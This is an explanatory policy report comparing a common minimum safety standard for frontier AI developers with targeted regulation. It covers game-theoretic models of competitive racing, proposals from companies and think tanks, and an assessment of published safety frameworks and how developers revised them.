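# A common minimum safety standard for frontier AI developers, and how far regulation should be targeted

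## What are a common safety standard and targeted regulation?

A common safety standard for frontier AI is a set of minimum safety duties that would bind every company building the most capable AI models. Its supporters mostly fear that, without one, competition will reward whichever company takes the least care. Targeted regulation covers only particular developers, particular risks, or both. Its supporters mostly fear badly designed rules, which can burden small firms, slow research and protect the leading companies from competition. The two ideas are compatible, because a rule can be identical for every company it covers and still cover very few. They are often presented as rivals, but much of the real dispute is about which developers and risks to cover and how strict the duties should be.

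### The companies and their models

Most current AI products run on foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level.

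The group of frontier AI developers changes over time. The California report's examples from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. In May 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Six companies are on both lists. A statute needs a definition to settle whether it covers the other three.

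Most definitions start from training compute. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is a total, not a speed. The most common figures in law are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, so developers run tens of thousands of chips side by side for weeks or months.

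Few companies develop frontier AI, mainly because it is so expensive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep building larger models. However, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a fairly small organization can produce a hugely influential model. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or modify them.

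### Which harms count as catastrophic

Much AI regulation has no bearing on the dispute over frontier developers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision systems. The dispute over frontier developers mostly concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or very large damage. US state laws typically set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

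The US bills that CSIS examined repeatedly cover a few ways AI could cause harm on that scale. A model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime with little human involvement. Most of the bills also cover loss of control, where a model acts in ways its developer can no longer direct or stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader, and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

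A fake intimate image or a biased hiring tool can seriously harm someone and still fall far below these thresholds. Other laws deal with such cases. The federal Take It Down Act, for example, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without the subject's consent, whatever tool produced them.

### Three choices in every law

Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI laws by the harm they address, the design of the intervention and the actor they target. For frontier AI, these criteria are which risks a law addresses, what it requires and whom it covers.

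Curl and Rozenshtein count seven stages in the AI industry, from chip designers to users, and a law could put duties on any of them. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models or uses. US law already takes a similar approach in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. Whatever the target, lawmakers usually set a threshold, a measured level of compute, spending or revenue at which legal duties begin. A developer above the threshold is called a covered developer.

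What the law then demands can take three forms. Take a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen:

- A disclosure rule would require the developer to publish or report how it tests for that ability and what it found.
- A process rule would require the developer to run the test, or to let outsiders run it, without fixing what the result must be.
- A performance rule would forbid release if the model, with its safeguards switched on, still gave a novice substantial help.

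Nearly every proposal includes safety frameworks and third-party audits. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing a model for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do if it finds them. In a third-party audit, a body outside the company checks its models or practices.

Each kind of duty has its own weakness. A developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing a feeble plan. Under a pure process rule, it can run the required test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. Performance rules close both gaps but need a reliable measure of danger. That is hard to get because, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out, no one-off certificate can cover every setting in which a model might operate or every tool it might later use, including tools that do not exist yet. The commentary proposes a safety management system with continuous evaluation in real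 use, which is closer to a process rule. Another option is to state the required result loosely. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests requiring companies to impose no "intolerable risks" on society while letting them choose the method. Someone would have to decide later what "intolerable" means.

### How a rule can be uniform and targeted at once

Two hypothetical laws show how the choices combine. The first covers all 20,000 companies in a country that sell a product with AI in it, and requires each to publish two pages a year on how it checks that product for harm of any kind. A tutoring start-up with three employees has the same duty as Google. The second law covers only the five developers with the largest training runs, and only the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. It forbids these developers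 to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for all four risks and found the danger below a fixed level.

Both laws are uniform because each treats everyone it covers alike, but only the second is targeted. If compliance takes each company ten hours a year under the first law and 20,000 under the second, the broad, light law takes 200,000 hours a year across the country and the narrow, strict one takes 100,000. The start-up spends ten hours under the first and none under the second. These numbers are made up, but in general nobody can judge a law's burden from its strictness alone. However, the narrow law doesn't cover a sixth developer with a slightly smaller training run, and it does nothing about fraud or fake images.

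In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed something close to the second law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and whose AI revenue or research spending is very large. It lists the same four risks and would have a government agency hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standards.

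If a law requires every covered developer to write and follow a safety framework, the duty is uniform on paper, but one developer may promise far less than another. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that current state laws require frameworks but do not guarantee that they are adequate. A common standard in the full sense also sets minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

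### Anthropic's 2024 case for targeting

*The case for targeted regulation*, published by Anthropic in October 2024, is an early and influential statement of the targeted position from a company that would itself be regulated. It appeared weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier safety bill. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and offered its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a prototype for law. The policy uses if-then rules, under which stronger security and safeguards become mandatory only if tests show that a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. Models below that level face no further delay.

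Anthropic wanted three elements in any law. The first was transparency: companies would publish policies of this kind and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way to verify that the statements were true. The second was an incentive for better practice, because a company that only had to publish a policy could declare very weak safeguards. The third was simplicity and focus, because Anthropic thought one of the worst outcomes for preventing catastrophes would be for people to associate that work with burdensome or illogical rules.

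The second element matters most, and Anthropic left it open. Regulators might name the threats a framework must address and leave the details to companies, specify the standards a framework must meet, or compare frameworks and hold to account any company that was obviously below the level of its peers. Specifying the standards would create a binding common minimum, while comparing frameworks would amount to a disclosure rule with some added pressure on companies. People who favor either approach could therefore endorse the essay.

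Anthropic was more definite about regulation by use, and thought it made more sense to regulate properties of the underlying model instead, such as its safety measures. A consumer chatbot is fully general, and the same model writes code, summarizes documents and could in principle help with an attack, so a regulator would have to anticipate every use in advance. Anthropic granted that distinctions by use may work better for business software built on a model, but added that most such software still lets users send the model arbitrary requests. It also argued that the base model is the easiest thing to track, because training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. It wanted rules for open-weight models to be based on measured risk and neither favor nor penalize publishing the weights.

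Anthropic conceded that no regulation would impose "literally zero burden". It said the aim should be a large reduction in catastrophic risk for a small and manageable compliance cost, but gave no figure for either. It also suggested that safety requirements might speed progress, since its own safety research had brought unexpected benefits to AI science in general, but this is the company's account of its own work. A developer that already has a safety policy would also find a law modeled on it cheaper to obey than a rival starting from nothing would. Anthropic's claims about cost therefore need independent support, though none of this refutes its argument.

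By June 2026, Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had earlier favored transparency because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had resolved this uncertainty. He now called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft.

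### The main positions

Supporters of a binding common standard want government to decide what counts as adequate safety and to hold every frontier developer to it. ARI would have federal examiners check a handful of developers against minimum standards that can rise over time. A stricter version reached the Senate in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care) with a power to block unsafe models.

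Others would require only disclosure, at least for now. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and test results and face penalties for lying about them, as Anthropic proposed in July 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, although Illinois also requires an outside evaluation.

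OpenAI takes a position between these two camps. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it accepts annual audits and a mandatory government evaluation before developers publicly release the most capable models. But the government would only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

A third camp would regulate uses instead of models. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, compares a model to a hammer, saying that the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how hammers are made. Steven Koonin writes in a Hoover Institution paper that rules on use can work within a country, while no single country can hold back AI development worldwide. But regulating uses is not always lighter than regulating models. A rule on AI in hiring reaches every employer that screens applicants with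 software, and Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a newsletter post, endorses the view that use-based regulation is often far broader.

Finally, some people want no substantial new rules yet. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The White House has leaned the same way, preferring a light national framework and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

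Suspicion about motives is common to all of these camps. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. But government can intervene even without a statute. CSIS recounts that in June 2026 federal officials used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. By August, ARI was complaining that the administration regularly prevented frontier releases based on criteria it had never specified.

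## Why would competition make developers less careful?

The usual case for a common standard starts with the concern that a frontier developer that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Each developer therefore has a reason to take less care than all of them would like. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a race to the bottom and thinks it could happen whether or not anyone intends it. A simple numerical example can illustrate the argument, and several published models test when it holds.

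### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell competing AI models and each earns 10. Careful testing costs a firm 2. A firm that skips testing while its rival tests gets to market sooner and takes 4 of the rival's earnings. But skipping makes an accident that would hurt the whole industry more likely, so each firm that skips reduces both firms' expected earnings by 3 each.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
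|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 8 (rival 8) | 1 (rival 11) |
| **Firm skips** | 11 (rival 1) | 4 (rival 4) |

If both firms test, each makes 10 − 2 = 8. If only one skips testing, it makes 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and its rival makes 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1. If both skip, neither wins customers from the other, and each makes 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

A firm makes 3 more by skipping, whether its rival is careful (11 instead of 8) or careless (4 instead of 1). So both firms skip and make 4, although each would make 8 if both were careful. This happens even if neither firm is reckless or misjudges the danger, because each counts only the half of the accident loss that falls on itself.

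A fine above 3 for skipping testing makes testing the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a fine of 4, a firm that skips testing gets 7 if its rival tests, compared with 8 if it tests too. If the rival skips, the firm gets 0 by skipping and 1 by testing. But this assumes the regulator catches every breach. If it catches only a quarter of them, a fine of 4 costs a careless firm 1 on average, and the fine has to exceed 12 for testing to be the better choice.

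If the rule binds only one of the firms, that firm tests and its rival skips testing. The firm that tests makes 1, down from 4 before the rule, while its rival makes 11. This difference illustrates the fairness argument for a common standard. A one-sided rule also provides only half the safety benefit, because each firm's expected accident loss falls from 6 to 3 instead of to zero.

The firms could try to agree, but each would still gain 3 by cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two executives who seem to see their own position this way. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Felstead points to another obstacle in the US. Agreements between competitors to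 hold back a product are suspect under antitrust law, and even the possibility of an investigation may deter developers from cooperating on safety.

With everything else in the example unchanged, both firms skip testing to their own detriment only if the accident loss from each careless firm is between 1 and 6. If the loss is below 1, the firms make more when both skip. If it is above 6, a firm hurts itself by skipping even when its rival tests, so it would test without a rule. The table also covers only the two firms, so a loss they can tolerate could still be unacceptable to the public.

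### How dangerous does the race have to be?

The same three ranges appear in more elaborate models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race that lasts many rounds. An unsafe developer moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and it loses the round's income if someone exposes it. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and some copy their rival's previous move. More profitable strategies spread by imitation.

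When the final prize is close and large, the outcome depends almost entirely on speed. Let *s* be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. Han and colleagues show that developers as a group do better by being safe if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but that safe behavior spreads by itself only above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For a developer that gains 50 percent in speed by cutting corners, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development takes over, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, regulation has no effect. Below 33 percent, it reduces developers' welfare because the gain from speed outweighs the risk.

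If the prize is far off, ordinary income matters more than winning, and safe developers mostly do well without any pressure. In the middle range, developers are instead more careful than would be best for them as a group, and closer monitoring makes this worse. So the same safety rule could help in a short race but do harm in a long one.

This is a real argument against regulating automatically, but the model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff. In its basic version, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among all the competitors, which left the limits for a short race unchanged, but neither version includes losses to anyone outside the race. That is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as worth taking in the model. People who shared in the disaster but not in the prize would set a far lower limit on acceptable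 risk.

Some evidence suggests that real people behave as such models assume. In one race game, whose rules appear in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Their general attitude to risk did not explain this on its own. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than companies do, so these results support the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but they are little help in estimating how large the effect is.

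Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, think self-interested developers could sometimes slow down without any law. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than a firm's full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once it pulls ahead, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk tends to grow with the distance. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

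Keeping pace with safety research means giving up 1 − *g* of speed. If both firms do this, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), since its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with the danger of racing, measured as a constant hazard rate:

- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and neither would keep to a slower pace.
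- Between the two amounts, each firm races if it expects the other to race and slows down if it expects the other to slow down.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing flat out no longer makes sense for a firm even when its rival does it.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In the two-firm example above, the firms choose only once, and each always gains by cheating. In the middle case, each firm watches the other and can speed up in response, so a firm that cheats soon loses its advantage. A common rule would need less enforcement in this case, because obeying it is in each firm's interest as long as the others obey.

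The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the damage to everyone else. But if safety research starts far enough behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

### More developers, more risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that deals with the number of competitors and that most of the later papers cite. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster. The model also includes the teams' level of enmity toward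 each other. At zero they don't mind who wins, and at the maximum a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The formulas then give no risk of disaster with two teams and a 60 percent risk with five. A team's own low safety hurts it only if it wins. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, but reducing safety improves its chances by as much as it would with two. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk to 20 percent. More teams mean more risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety in this case and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

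In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They similarly find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

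They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. The article offers this as one reason some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure on each of them to race.

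Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can go into safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power might backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, credible commitments to go slower and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. But consolidation means fewer and larger developers, which is what critics of frontier regulation fear.

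### Should developers know how far ahead their rivals are?

Disclosure rules would tell developers more about each other, and modelling results differ on whether this is good. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be dangerous. In their model, with two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities again ranging from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When all capabilities are public, even the strongest team cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close behind.

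Fudenberg and Koh take nearly the opposite view. Developers have internal models they have not yet released, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm can use such models to race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, firms keep to a slower pace only if a rival would notice soon enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

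Delays in learning that a rival has stopped do even more damage in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, although they go at least as far as a monopolist would. If the delay is long enough, both may continue until disaster is certain. Firms also race to ruin if each thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops, even though both would otherwise have stopped. But faster detection can also hurt, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

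The disagreement comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much they need to risk to win. In the later models, firms keep watching each other and can respond, so they can use information to reward restraint and punish cheating. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and can change their plans in between, so the later models seem more realistic on this point. However, those models have only two firms, and it is harder to know whom to punish when there are six or seven.

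### A limit on speed or a safety requirement?

None of these models estimates the size of the problem, but Gan (2026) tries to in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three developers during what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, and each developer chooses its share for capability research. Total computing power doubles every six months regardless of what anyone does.

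Having a powerful model and training a more powerful one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and grows month by month, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they split the industry's value. Half of that value is a prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning it against a given rival by 2.5.

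Gan compares racing with a common rule that requires every developer to put the same share of its computing power into capability research, set at the level that maximizes the developers' joint value. When developers race, they put in 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent, the period lasts 69 months, and the probability falls to 5.8 percent.

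| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One developer cuts to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three race, each with 25% for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common speed limit, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed limit | 0.06% | 5.8% |

In Gan's model, one of three racing developers would accept another month of delay only if it removed 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. Part of the difference arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Most of it arises because a developer that delays alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize, whereas an equal delay by all three leaves everyone's chances unchanged. In most of Gan's cases, as in the older models, adding developers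 increases the danger. The probability of catastrophe would be 53 percent with two racing developers and 81 percent with four or five.

In this model, one developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than the rule would require. If a single developer cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut, to 10 percent, also achieves much less when one developer makes it alone. It lowers the probability to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made it.

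The speed limit in Gan's common rule is important. Most proposals for a common standard would require tests, audits and safety frameworks, and judging by the model, these would reduce the risk much less. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the original share, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Developers would feel safer and race harder, raising the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all of their remaining computing power. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety requirement would reduce the probability to 4.1 percent.

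Gan applies this model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary promise by six AI and chip companies to adopt safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the accord into law would make it binding but would not change that incentive. The audits could still reduce risk if they led to more or better safety work, but Gan does not try to measure how well they would work.

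The fall from 75 to 5.8 percent is therefore not a good estimate of the likely benefit of a testing or audit law. A government power to block unsafe releases might do better than audits alone. If a developer could not collect its prize until its model passed, it would gain less by arriving early with an unsafe one. But this is a guess, since Gan does not model such a power.

There are also good reasons not to take the percentages literally. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent starting probability of catastrophe are inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes that developers would race this hard, and shows only what a common limit might change if they did. When Gan starts from a 25 percent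 probability of catastrophe instead, the common limit reduces it to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

The result also depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. If developers learned nothing from it, delay would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. The calculation also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. Including what patients and other customers lose by waiting for better AI would favor a faster pace, while including what the public loses in a catastrophe would favor a slower one. A pace of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, so the case with a 12-month limit on delay is probably a better guide to what a government might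 attempt.

Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. He treats this as an ideal case because real publication is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign rivals. It still shows that openness need not speed up a race, although releasing a model's weights months after training it is very different from the immediate publication he describes.

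### When the argument fails

In the two-firm example, skipping tests is profitable because the firm saves 2 in testing costs and gains 4 in earnings from its rival, while its own accident loss is only 3. If any of these amounts changes enough, careful testing becomes more profitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

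**Customers might pay for safety.** If enough of them stay with the careful firm, the careless one wins less than 1 from its rival and loses money by skipping. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market where this pressure is strong. One company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

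This is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always makes companies careless, but it applies less well to frontier developers. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little in safety, because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit of that work. Tsoy's main model also has only one such company, so it has no rival to race. Most importantly, Tsoy considers common, low-impact errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. An agency soon notices if a chatbot invents refund rules, but it has no easy way to tell whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, and little commercial reason to find out.

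Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard below what companies already do changes nothing, while a higher one raises safety investment. If the standard is too strict, the supplier may leave the market or its customers may stop using the model. An earlier model that Tsoy discusses found that weak rules could reduce investment, but this does not happen once competition and bargaining over fees are included. Both effects of strict rules assume perfect enforcement. The fine of 12 in the two-firm example shows that this is a strong assumption.

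**Liability might make firms bear the harm they cause.** If a careless firm had to compensate its rival for the 3 it loses, skipping tests would bring no gain, and any further payment to the public would make testing the better choice. This works well for accidents that a company can afford. A developer worth a trillion dollars could pay for a $1 billion accident, but not for a pandemic that killed millions of people, and a court can't take more than the company has. In Gan's model, a catastrophe already destroys each developer's whole stake, and they race anyway. Liability would therefore have to apply earlier, for instance through penalties for dangerous conduct that didn't end in disaster, and it would then begin to resemble regulation.

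**Safety work might improve the product.** In the example, testing pays for itself if it brings in more than 3 in extra earnings. This is plausible for some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful. Felstead accepts that customers or the fear of costly regulation may create some profit motive for safe AI, but thinks fierce competition can distort it. The overlap between safety and usefulness is smallest for the precautions that matter most here. Holding back a finished model for two months to test whether it could help with a biological attack does nothing for an ordinary customer, and it gives rivals two months to catch up.

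## What happens when developers set their own standards?

Frontier developers have been writing their own safety rules since 2023, and their record is the closest thing to a real test of the race argument, which holds that competition makes developers less careful. If that is right, we would expect them to loosen their promises when rivals catch up or when a promise becomes expensive to keep. The record partly fits. The leading developers have all loosened commitments, and several of their policies allow weaker safeguards if a rival's are weak. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed or withheld powerful models when no law required it.

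### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was acceptable, and there was no penalty for breaking these promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published a framework and six that signed but published nothing. Mistral was one of the six, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so at least three companies that people often count as frontier developers had no published framework.

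The study, which began at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them with security and other safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned, 50 percent on one it addressed reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100 percent on one where it was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

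| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

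The benchmark describes a mature industry, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, so these scores should not be read as exam marks. The bottom row shows that a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most developers could promise far more without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Weak risk analysis is easier to excuse, because some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

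Low scores don't show that competition is to blame. One possible clue is that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best promise came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models can publish ambitious plans because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation would fit the race argument, but it isn't clear from the study which is right. G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which ranked third overall, also had SaferAI's help writing its framework.

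A company's practices can differ from its framework. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Other companies may do more than they promise. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, so it is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. For example, a promise to prevent "severe" harm means little unless the company defines "severe".

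### What the leading developers changed

In the summer of 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claimed, without giving examples, that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI broadly support the claim that developers walked back commitments, although some changes were minor and others strengthened the policies.

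Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it keeps a public log of them (Anthropic, 2026). It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued seven more versions by May 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

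The early revisions were smaller. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, and it disclosed several other failures to follow its own rules. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the change just as the standard was about to take effect for the first time, that same month.

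Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Its tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
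- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt regulation. Politicians instead gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.** Anthropic cited a RAND report's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

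Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports. This is unusually direct evidence for the race argument, because a developer gave up a safety commitment and named competition as part of the reason. It is not conclusive, because the biology tests would be just as ambiguous if Anthropic had no rivals, and any company would rather blame its competitors than itself. The promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, says the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

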